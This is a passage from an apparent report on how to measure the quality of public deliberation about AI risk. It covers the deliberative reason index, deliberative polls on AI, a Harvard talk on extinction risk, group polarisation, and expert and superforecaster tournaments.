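When the model included every factor, each extra level of group building was associated with a score 0.079 higher. Complexity (0.002) and expected impact (−0.002) had almost no effect on average. But the effects of group building and expected impact depended on how complex the issue was. The coefficients in *How Deliberation Happens* imply the following differences in score for one extra level of each.

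| | Simplest issues studied (complexity 1) | Most complex issues studied (complexity 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One more level of group building | −0.02 | +0.13 |
| One more level of expected impact | +0.25 | −0.07 |

A panel on frontier AI would be near the top of the complexity scale, so it should benefit greatly from group building and perhaps suffer slightly from a promise of influence. Niemeyer and colleagues suggest that people argue more strategically when they expect their conclusions to have an impact. The finding about influence is weaker than the one about group building, since only the lowest and highest levels of expected impact differed significantly.

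Both findings rest on regression coefficients that describe people's scores in the two surveys together, including the one they answered before any group building, so they do not isolate the gain. Simple averages of the forum results show the gain more directly. The 11 forums at levels 4 and 5 gained 0.20 on average and the other eight gained 0.06, with both sets starting at about 0.3. That is encouraging, but forums were not randomly assigned to levels, and the organisers who invested in group building may also have done other things better.

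A group's score can also rise because dissenters leave. In one forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics walked out when they realised that their views would not prevail, and the group's score improved after they left. Anyone who reports a DRI gain for an AI panel should therefore also report who left.

### Votes, stakeholders and influence

A reanalysis published in 2025 added three Swiss forums, for a total of 22 forums and 427 participants. It measured each forum's change with Hedges' g, which divides the change by the spread of individual scores and corrects for small groups. The average was 0.89, a large effect by the usual conventions. Fourteen forums made statistically significant gains, and five made gains that were not significant. Three got worse, one of them significantly.

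The results varied far more than chance would explain. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 0.78, nearly as large as the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, roughly one forum in eight leaves its members reasoning less consistently than before.

To find out why, the reanalysis looked for combinations of conditions that went with success or failure.

| Result | Combination of conditions |
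|---|---|
| Clear gain | Ordinary citizens, a simple issue and strong influence on the decision |
| Clear gain | Ordinary citizens, strong group building, at least three days, no vote and little influence |
| Little or no gain | Stakeholders with strong influence |
| Little or no gain | A vote, a short meeting, no group building and little influence |

In the Italian town of Valsamoggia, an improvised vote during a short forum pushed people into taking sides, possibly by shifting their attention from understanding the issue to winning. The evidence against voting is weak because none of the forums combined a vote with strong group building, so the lack of such preparation might have caused the harm. The finding about stakeholders also rests on very few groups, but it is a reason to be careful about seating AI developers and campaigners as panel members rather than having them appear as witnesses.

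If a government had promised to follow the advice of an assembly on AI, the assembly would fit neither of the successful combinations, because the issue is too complex for one and the assembly's influence too strong for the other. It could still succeed, as the Australian citizens' jury on genome editing dealt with a fairly complex technology, advised decision-makers directly and gained 0.13 on the index.

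### Good conduct without better reasoning

The DQI and the DRI would be redundant if people who argued well always came to reason more consistently. *The Deliberative Deficit* (August 2026) tested whether this happens with language models, which are very good at polite, well-justified argument. Groups of five AI agents discussed a topic from a real citizens' assembly over two rounds and answered the DRI survey before and after. The experiment crossed 12 topics with 11 combinations of models and three sets of instructions, and repeated each five times, for 1,980 runs. A third of the runs were controls, in which the agents answered the survey twice with no discussion in between.

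| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct (AQuA score, 0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity of views before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 | −1.21 |

The models gained only about 30% as much in DRI as people did, even when their instructions explained how to deliberate well. When the instructions only told them to deliberate, the gain was not reliably different from zero. The models did best on a practical question about a bridge (a gain of about 0.24) and got worse on contested questions such as Swiss healthcare reform and how to respond to begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

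This may be because the agents rarely defended incompatible positions in the transcripts, though they acknowledged one another and built on one another's points. At the start, their views were only about a third as diverse as people's, so they had few real differences to work through. A group that starts in close agreement may also have less room to improve its score.

A small follow-up of 60 discussions gave the agents contrasting viewpoints based on real participants' answers. This made them more diverse than the human groups, but their DRI still did not improve. The agents came to agree more about considerations but not about policies, whereas in the human assemblies, agreement grew more about policies than about considerations.

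The comparison with people is only approximate, because the human conduct scores come from Europolis and the human DRI scores from other events, and because citizens' assemblies give people far more time than the models' two rounds of discussion. The study also used models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced. These limitations don't affect the main point that a group can score highly for conduct while its reasoning hardly changes, so an organiser who measured only conduct would have judged these discussions a success.

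It is less certain whether the two qualities also diverge so sharply in human groups. Niemeyer and colleagues left it to later research to compare DRI and DQI scores for the same forums.

### Consistent but wrong

Suppose every member of a panel shares Femi's false belief that AI companies don't test their models for dangerous uses. If the members all give the same ratings and the same rankings, the panel still scores a perfect 1. The DRI cannot detect a shared mistake because it doesn't check people's conclusions against an outside standard.

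Niemeyer and colleagues expect good deliberation to expose indefensible claims, because members have to take all the relevant considerations into account. As with the DQI, this works only if someone present knows the facts. They acknowledge that a group could raise its score by unconsciously adopting the framework of the experts who brief it, though they think this is unlikely when the speakers represent different sides. A panel on AI risks that heard only from safety researchers, or only from developers, would lack that protection.

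The same neutrality is useful where experts disagree, because researchers can calculate the DRI without deciding who is right about the chance of an AI catastrophe. But a high DRI does not rule out factual errors, so researchers need a separate test for those.

### Choosing the statements

The index can reflect only the considerations in the survey. If the survey about the pause omitted foreign developers, Chris's change of mind would alter his ranking but not his ratings, and the score would change for no visible reason. Niemeyer and Veri (2022), in *Deliberative Reason Index*, recommend pilot tests to check that a survey covers the relevant considerations and options.

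Writing the statements usually takes interviews and a long study of media coverage. Flechtner automated much of this work for a 100-member Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs. His software sorts news articles into themes by comparing them with sample statements, and a language model then drafts considerations and policy options from the most relevant articles. People choose the final set. He also tried the method on food policy and compared the results with a survey that researchers had written by hand.

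Automation makes the DRI cheaper and lets researchers draw on far more material, but worries that journalists have ignored will still be missing from the survey. AI also changes so quickly that a statement may become false between the first survey and the last, and rewriting it would spoil the comparison between surveys.

The length of the survey matters too, because people who answer at random can get a respectable score. Two people's random answers tend to have correlations close to zero on both the statements and the policies, and the formula treats the small gap between those correlations as consistency. Veri simulated this with a version that correlates statements with policies instead of comparing pairs of people. Random answers scored 0.39 in groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100, but those figures don't carry over to the usual method. By a rough calculation, random answers would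 average about 0.1 under the usual method with 30 statements and five policies, and nearly 0.4 with ten policies. A score of 0.4 could therefore be meaningful with five policies but little better than chance with ten.

Veri proposes a correction for pairs in which both correlations are weaker than 0.2. It made little difference in five real forums, where people had not answered at random. However, the printed formula would raise the score by shrinking the gaps for these weak pairs, whereas the corrected scores he reports are lower. Until this discrepancy is resolved, a permutation test is a safer check. *deliberr* (2026), a software package for calculating the DRI, can run one. It rearranges the data thousands of times and counts how often the rearranged data produce a score at least as high as the real one.

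### Few control groups

People might answer more consistently the second time simply because they have seen the survey before or have read the briefing material. A control group helps to rule out the effect of repeating the survey, and one that also gets the briefing would help to rule out the effect of reading it. Only three of the 19 forums had a control group, and two of those shared one.

| Group | DRI before | DRI after | Change |
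|---|---|---|---|
| Uppsala, control | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| Uppsala, briefed on how to deliberate | 0.34 | 0.53 | +0.19 |
| Uppsala, group building and mindfulness | 0.43 | 0.67 | +0.24 |
| Australian genome editing, control | 0.43 | 0.45 | +0.02 |
| Australian genome editing, citizens' jury | 0.34 | 0.47 | +0.13 |

All three deliberating groups improved more than their controls, which is good evidence that something about the forums helped. But the DRI of the 20-person Uppsala control group fell by 0.12 without any deliberation, a slightly larger change than the average gain across the 19 forums. In groups this small, a change of that size can come from noise, so a gain of 0.1 from an AI panel without a control group would be very weak evidence that deliberation helped. The analysis also covers only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated, and only 12 of 86 in one forum.

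## Quality as informed opinion: deliberative polls and what changes minds

A panel whose members share a false belief can score well on both the DQI and the DRI. Researchers who use the standard of informed opinion rely mainly on deliberative polls. They look for false beliefs directly by testing what people know before and after they deliberate. They also track how opinions change, assuming that people who have studied an issue and heard the arguments are a better guide to public judgment than people answering a pollster's call.

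### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, began developing deliberative polling in the late 1980s and ran the first poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) put his lab's total at more than 150 polls in *DeliberationBench*.

In October 2023 the lab and Meta, the company that owns Facebook, held a forum on how AI chatbots should behave, with separate events in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the steps:

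1. *First survey.* The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a control group.
2. *Briefing.* Participants could study 38 policy proposals, with arguments for and against. An advisory committee had vetted the materials.
3. *Small groups.* People discussed the proposals by video in groups of about ten, with an automated moderator. Each group agreed on questions for the experts.
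4. *Expert sessions.* Panels of experts who disagreed with one another answered the questions in front of everyone. These sessions alternated with the small groups over a weekend.
5. *Second survey.* Participants rated the proposals again, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

Unlike a citizens' assembly, the groups in a deliberative poll don't have to agree on anything or write recommendations. An opinion that stays the same is also a finding, because participants still hold it after hearing the counterarguments.

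Sample quality varies. YouGov recruits from panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys, then weights the results to match the population. A Norwegian experiment on AI in the public sector instead began with a random sample of 24,001 people. Only 207 took part, and 61% of them had higher education, compared with 36% of those who did not take part.

### What the control group is for

Suppose that support for a two-year pause in AI development rises from 50% to 62% among people who attend a deliberative poll. Over the same period it rises from 50% to 54% in a control group that answers both surveys but attends nothing. The controls may have seen a frightening news story, or the first survey may have prompted them to read about AI. The deliberators presumably felt the same influences, so researchers subtract the controls' change from theirs:

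net effect = (62 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 8 points.

This calculation, a "difference in differences", works even if the two groups start at different levels, but it assumes they would have changed equally without the event. Control groups matter especially for AI, because a product launch or an accident could easily fall between the two surveys.

Even with a control group, a deliberative poll may be too small to distinguish an 8-point effect from chance. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll with 202 participants and 273 controls from across the United States, plus 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. If a fifth of each group switched sides between surveys, the margin of error on a net effect would be about 8 points for the national sample and 16 for Colorado, so an 8-point effect in Colorado would be very weak evidence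 that deliberation changed opinions.

People who drop out are a harder problem. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which analyses opinion change in several of the lab's online polls, describes assignment to the event or the control group as random. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but in the 2023 forum only 38.9% of the people invited to the event completed it, while 73.8% of the controls finished. Those who spent a weekend at the event may have been more open to changing their minds, and subtracting the controls' change doesn't correct for that. Organisers could check by giving the second survey to people who were invited but didn't attend.

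### What knowledge questions add

People might change their opinions because they learned something or because they went along with the group. Knowledge questions help to separate the two. If support for the pause rose by 16 points among people who learned the relevant facts and by 2 points among everyone else, learning would be the more likely explanation, though the people who learned most may also differ in other ways.

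The best published example comes from Meta's November 2025 forum on AI glasses and other wearables. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked 319 American participants the same multiple-choice questions before and after the forum.

| Question | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| What "frontier AI" means | 51.2 | 78.7 |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1 | 60.3 |
| What a "hallucination" by a language model is | 38.4 | 55.0 |
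| How AI models learn | 40.0 | 47.2 |
| What kind of data language models use | 12.0 | 13.4 |

People learned the vocabulary of AI much better than how it works. Their understanding of how it works may be even weaker than the scores suggest, because some people guess correctly. If the question on how models learn had four options and everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, 47% correct would mean that only about 30% knew it. This weak understanding matters little when people discuss where AI glasses may be worn, but it would matter a great deal if they were discussing whether developers can control the goals a model learns.

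Knowledge questions can also catch errors like Femi's belief that AI companies don't test their models for dangerous uses. But they can't settle the central disputes about AI risk, because a fair test could include only questions that Hinton and LeCun would mark the same way. They would mark "would a highly capable system resist correction?" differently.

### The polls on AI

| Poll | Participants | Controls | Subject |
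|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, June and September 2022 | 118 | 89 | AI in decisions on refugees, sick leave and parole |
| Meta, four countries, October 2023 | 1,545 | 1,108 | Chatbots |
| United States, October 2025 | 202 | 273 | Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms |
| Colorado, October 2025 | 52 | 67 | The same law |
| Industry-wide forum, United States and India, November 2025 | 503 | None mentioned | AI agents |
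| Meta, United States, November 2025 | 319 | Number not given | AI glasses and other wearables |

The Norwegian experiment has the clearest net effects. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, found that people became more willing to let the state use AI after deliberating. The study's supplement reports net gains in support of 0.85 to 1.00 points on a seven-point scale. On parole, the deliberators' average rose from 3.6 to 4.5, crossing the midpoint from opposition to support, while the controls stayed at about 3.5. The deliberators also reported knowing more about AI, but they were not tested. Because they had read the material, talked and heard experts, the experiment cannot show that knowledge changed their minds.

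In the wearables forum, opposition to letting glasses record at any time rose by 18 points, from 54.7% to 72.7%. Little of that rise came from people changing sides, as the share with no opinion fell by 9.4 points and the share in the middle by 6.4, but the share in favour by only 2.2. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose almost as much, from 62.7% to 80.4%, but 12.1 of those 17.7 points came from a fall in opposition. These are before-and-after changes. The lab's report compares participants with controls only at the start, so the net effects could be smaller.

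The published summaries of the other two 2025 events give no figures for opinion change. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) report that participants in the industry-wide forum welcomed agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to those uses if the agent had to get approval before acting.

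Participants in Meta's forums, including a 2024 forum in five more countries, tended to leave with a better opinion of AI. The share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten national samples, by between 1.1 points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. Americans started less positive in 2025 (38.2%) than in 2023 (49.8%), but their opinion improved during both forums.

Almost none of this work concerns catastrophic risk. None of the titles in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* refers to catastrophic misuse, loss of control or extinction, and the Colorado law covers algorithmic decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The most closely related questions in these polls are about how much an AI agent or a pair of smart glasses may do without permission. We can't infer from the results what an informed public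 would think about a pause in AI development.

The sponsors may partly explain the choice of subjects, since a company has more commercial reason to ask what people want from its glasses than whether it should stop building larger models. The Research Council of Norway funded the Norwegian experiment, according to *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, the project's page at NORCE, the research institute that hosted it. Meta helped to organise its own forums and chose the countries for the 2023 one. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the industry-wide forum. Neither the two announcements of that forum nor Stanford's page on the October 2025 poll names a funder.

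### A hard case: the Harvard event

The nearest thing to a before-and-after study of views on extinction risk comes from a book talk. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

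For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at the beginning and end of the event. They asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

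That headline overstates how much opinions moved. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. Opinions moved most among those who had heard least about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up (%) | Moved down (%) | Average change (points) |
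|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

The study had no control group, but outside news is unlikely to explain the change because the surveys were about an hour apart. The audience and the speaker are bigger problems. People who choose to attend a talk with that title are unusual, and 93% of attendees already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate on a similar question, which didn't include the assumption about unimpeded development, was 5%. The main speaker had co-written both the book and the study. Although answers were anonymous, some attendees may have reported higher estimates because they knew what the event was for.

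The event was also not deliberation in this report's sense, because most of the audience listened without exchanging reasons with one another. It is still a useful case because many public discussions of AI risk are more like a book talk than a deliberative poll.

### When is a change of mind justified?

Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift over an even split between rises and falls. This is strong evidence that audience members changed their views, but it isn't evidence about whether the change was justified.

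Bayes' rule gives one way to judge whether a change of mind is reasonable. Someone who raises her probability that unimpeded AI development ends in catastrophe from 50% to 70% has changed the odds from 1:1 to 7:3. That change is reasonable if what she heard was about 2.3 times as likely in a world where the catastrophe happens as in a world where it doesn't. An eloquent talk alone doesn't meet that standard, because an author promoting a book would give one in either world. A new fact might meet it, and so might an argument she had overlooked and can't answer.

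Newcomers' views may have shifted because they had the most to learn or because they had the fewest objections ready. Their confidence also rose, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but anyone who hears mainly one side is likely to become more confident. A newcomer who had just learned how deeply specialists disagree might sensibly have become less sure. The result for self-described experts doesn't help settle the question because it depends on two people out of ten.

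A better study would add a well-prepared sceptic and vary the speaking order. Organisers could randomly assign half of the audience to hear Soares first and the other half to hear the sceptic first, then survey everyone after each talk. If both halves finished near the same estimate, that would suggest people had weighed the two cases together. If each half finished close to the speaker it had heard last, the estimates would deserve little weight.

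The surveys could also ask attendees factual questions that both speakers had approved, and have them state the strongest objection to their own view. Kestin's suggestion that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing would make a good test. Attendees could also rate separate premises, such as whether developers would notice a dangerous system in time to correct it. If someone's estimate of extinction risk rose but their ratings of the premises stayed the same, that would look more like a reaction to the mood in the room than a reasoned conclusion. A final survey a month later would show whether the change had lasted.

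Hewitt and colleagues instead propose judging the process. They treat deliberative polls as a standard for legitimate influence, because participants hear balanced evidence and opposing views before they decide. By that standard the Harvard shift falls short, whether or not Soares is right. I think this is a sensible default, but it can't be sufficient, because people sometimes learn something true and important from a partisan. Hewitt and colleagues also concede that whoever has to choose the briefing material can't be neutral.

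The same scrutiny should apply to shifts in the opposite direction. People became more positive about AI at events that Meta helped to run, and more afraid of it at a Harvard event with a speaker who had written a book on extinction. Both changes may be justified, since chatbots can be useful now and their successors dangerous later. But anyone who dismisses the Harvard result because of the speaker should also check who set the agenda at Meta's events.

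### Group polarisation

Discussion can push people towards extremes even without a persuasive speaker. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that members of a deliberating group tend to end up further in the direction they already leaned. If four people rate their support for a pause at 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10, he would expect them to average more than 7 after talking.

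The idea of group polarization grew out of experiments in the 1960s. James Stoner found that groups discussing hypothetical dilemmas often chose riskier options than their members had chosen alone. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni then found that French students who liked Charles de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and that their criticism of Americans grew harsher. In 2005 Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private answers, and opinions within the groups became more alike.

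Sunstein gives two main reasons why discussion often makes a group's views more extreme. A group that leans one way will produce more arguments for that side, so its members hear a skewed sample. People also want others to think well of them and adjust their positions once they see where the group stands. Both could affect a panel on AI, especially one that recruits people who are already worried.

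Fishkin and his colleagues reply that the Colorado groups lacked the features that make deliberation work. A deliberative poll mixes people with different views, gives them balanced material and a moderator, and doesn't ask them for a joint verdict. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* claims that moderated discussion among diverse people appears to reduce polarisation even on highly contested issues. Data that Hewitt and colleagues collected from four American polls support this claim. After deliberation, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and answers became less spread out.

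That is good evidence against the fear that deliberation drives the parties apart. But it doesn't rule out the whole sample moving further in the direction it already leaned, and the wearables forum shows signs of this. Of the 12 statistically significant changes in average support for proposals about AI glasses, ten were away from the midpoint, in the direction participants favoured at the start. Sunstein's theory would predict that pattern, but it could also occur if the majority was right from the beginning and heard good arguments for its view. A fair test would compare the small groups to see whether those that happened to lean further one way at the start also moved further that way.

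Mixing people is harder when opinion is lopsided. Only 8% of Americans think AI is developing too slowly. If a poll of 300 people were split at random into 30 groups of ten, about 13 groups would have nobody who holds that view, even if the full sample were representative. Nearly all the groups would include someone who doesn't think AI is moving too fast, so they wouldn't be echo chambers, but many would never hear the case for acceleration from a person who believes it. Organisers could deliberately assign people who hold that view to groups, or rely on the briefing and the experts to make the case.

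### Reading or talking

An ordinary control group can show that the event as a whole had an effect, but not which part produced it. To separate the parts, researchers need another group that reads the briefing but never meets. If support for the pause rose by 4 points among the controls, 9 among the readers and 12 among the full participants, reading would account for 5 of the 8 net points and the rest of the event for 3.

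Organisers can also survey participants partway through the process. In South Korea's 2017 poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, organisers surveyed people at the start, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). This let them see how far opinion had moved before the final session.

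In 2010 Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and others reported an experiment inside a deliberative poll in the New Haven area of Connecticut. Half the participants discussed airport expansion and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns, while the other half discussed them in reverse order. A survey between the two discussions isolated the effect of discussion itself. Discussion changed views on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, far more than views on the airport, a well-known local controversy. It may therefore change views more on an unfamiliar question, such as who should inspect AI laboratories, than on whether AI is dangerous.

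Private reflection beforehand can also improve group discussion. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, groups whose members had first thought the issue through with a chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the DQI than groups that had not reflected or had reflected without help. This result is about how people argued, not how much their views changed, so it can't show whether private reflection or discussion changes more minds.

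Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to a chatbot, most about one of 12 topics from earlier deliberative polls and the rest about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Across 65 proposals, people who discussed policy tended to change their views in the same direction as the poll participants had, while those who discussed travel showed no such pattern. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans didn't narrow as it had in the polls. One explanation is that information and arguments set the direction of change, while meeting opponents brings the two sides closer. Hewitt and colleagues suggest another, that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the polls also differed from the chatbot conversations in length, materials and participants.

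Fishkin would not be satisfied with reading alone, even if it moved opinion as far as deliberation does. He told Colorado Politics that people who deliberate "do not just acquire information" but also come to a considered judgment about the arguments. A person who reads a briefing on AI risk can also reach such a judgment, but nobody will notice if she skips the pages she dislikes. If reading produces most of the change, who writes the briefing will matter more than who runs the discussion.

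## Quality as accuracy: forecasts of AI risk and structured disagreement

People can study a balanced briefing, hear both sides and still be wrong about what will happen. Epistemic democrats, who value deliberation because it helps groups find correct answers, would count that as a failure. They judge a method, though, by how often it succeeds, since even a group that reasons well will sometimes be unlucky. This standard suits AI risk because much of the argument is about forecasts, but many of those forecasts can't be checked for decades.

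### The argument from diversity

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that ordinary people can do well by this standard. In her view, a group solves hard problems better when its members think in different ways, even if each is less able than a specialist. One of her examples is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a juror from a rough neighbourhood knows how people hold a switchblade and an elderly juror notices that a witness has marks from glasses on her nose.

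Landemore draws on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, each person improves a solution until they get stuck, then hands it to someone else. The group gets stuck only where every member does. The best individual problem-solvers often think alike and get stuck in the same places, so a random group can outperform a group of them. Landemore adds that nobody knows beforehand which differences will matter, so the safest course is to include everyone, or a random sample if there are too many people.

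The argument depends on several conditions:

- The problem is hard enough that no individual always finds the best answer.
- Every member is competent enough to get stuck in only a limited number of places.
- Whenever the group has less than the best answer, at least one member can see an improvement.
- The group is reasonably large and comes from a big, varied pool.
- Members agree on which of any two answers is better.

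The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is almost trivial once one grants its assumptions. For a panel on AI, the last condition is the most troublesome. Ana and Ben disagree about whether a lower risk is worth a two-year delay, so they also disagree about what counts as an improvement. When they are only forecasting, both want an accurate estimate, but neither can tell whether 3% is closer to the truth than 0.4%. Landemore's argument fits Dana's suggestion of compulsory outside testing much better, because the others could all examine whether it met their concerns.

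### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events she calls 20% likely will happen. It takes many forecasts to check this, and someone can be well calibrated without knowing much, by always stating the historical average. The Brier score also rewards people for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question it is

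(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022 a group of skilled forecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, which scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. A group of specialists had given it 8.6%, which scores 0.84. Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.

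The Brier score, where lower is better, gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but states p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q.

Squared errors also put a number on the value of diversity. For any group,

error of the average forecast = average error of the members − spread of their forecasts,

where the spread is the mean squared distance from the average forecast. Suppose one person says 10%, another says 50%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. Their average forecast of 30% scores 0.49, and the difference of 0.04 is exactly the spread. Averaging therefore never does worse than the members do on average. But it can't rescue a group whose members all err in the same direction, as both groups did over the Olympiad.

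### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or long-run risk in general. The rest were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The best-known of these contests ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from an American intelligence agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions in that contest were mostly about geopolitical events less than a year away.

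Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the four stages in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Participants made forecasts alone and explained them.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and specialists with specialists, and revised their forecasts.
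3. The organisers merged the teams so that the two kinds had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers couldn't reward accuracy on questions that would stay open for decades, so they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would forecast. This encourages people to understand their opponents, though a high score shows only that someone knows what others think.

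| Forecast for 2100 | Specialists in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction: first forecast | 6% | 0.5% |
| AI causes human extinction: final forecast | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids or other non-human causes lead to extinction | 0.004% | Almost the same |

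The gap between the two groups' forecasts of extinction from AI roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start. Karger puts little weight on the change, partly because news during those months may have caused it. The near-perfect agreement about asteroids is more informative, because it suggests that the specialists weren't simply more pessimistic about everything and that the two groups could agree when they had a historical rate to start from.

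Discussion even increased disagreement among some forecasters about when advanced AI would arrive. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of specialists' estimates grew by 35%.

### Why they stayed apart

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same prior beliefs and know one another's current estimates. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. It is plainly false for AI, since some people start from the long history of overhyped technology and others from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived.

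Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, that people looked for evidence to confirm their views and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate does look like a bias. The pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who expects exponential progress would also make ordinary predictions for next year and alarming ones for 2080.

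The format probably contributed too. Participants argued on an online platform with no required hours, and nobody guided them towards the source of a disagreement. Karger recalls specialists citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates and superforecasters replying that these were just one philosopher's opinion, after which neither side made progress.

Critics of the tournament suspected that many participants were not properly familiar with the arguments for AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This fits the critics' suspicion, but the result could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

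### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
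| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single mistake about the pace of AI could produce all four failures, so they shouldn't be counted as independent. Even as one mistake, it was large. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the specialists in 2030.

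Both groups underestimated progress on AI but overestimated it on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile. The median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, as expected from the averaging formula. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

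Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so none of this shows whose extinction estimate to trust. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

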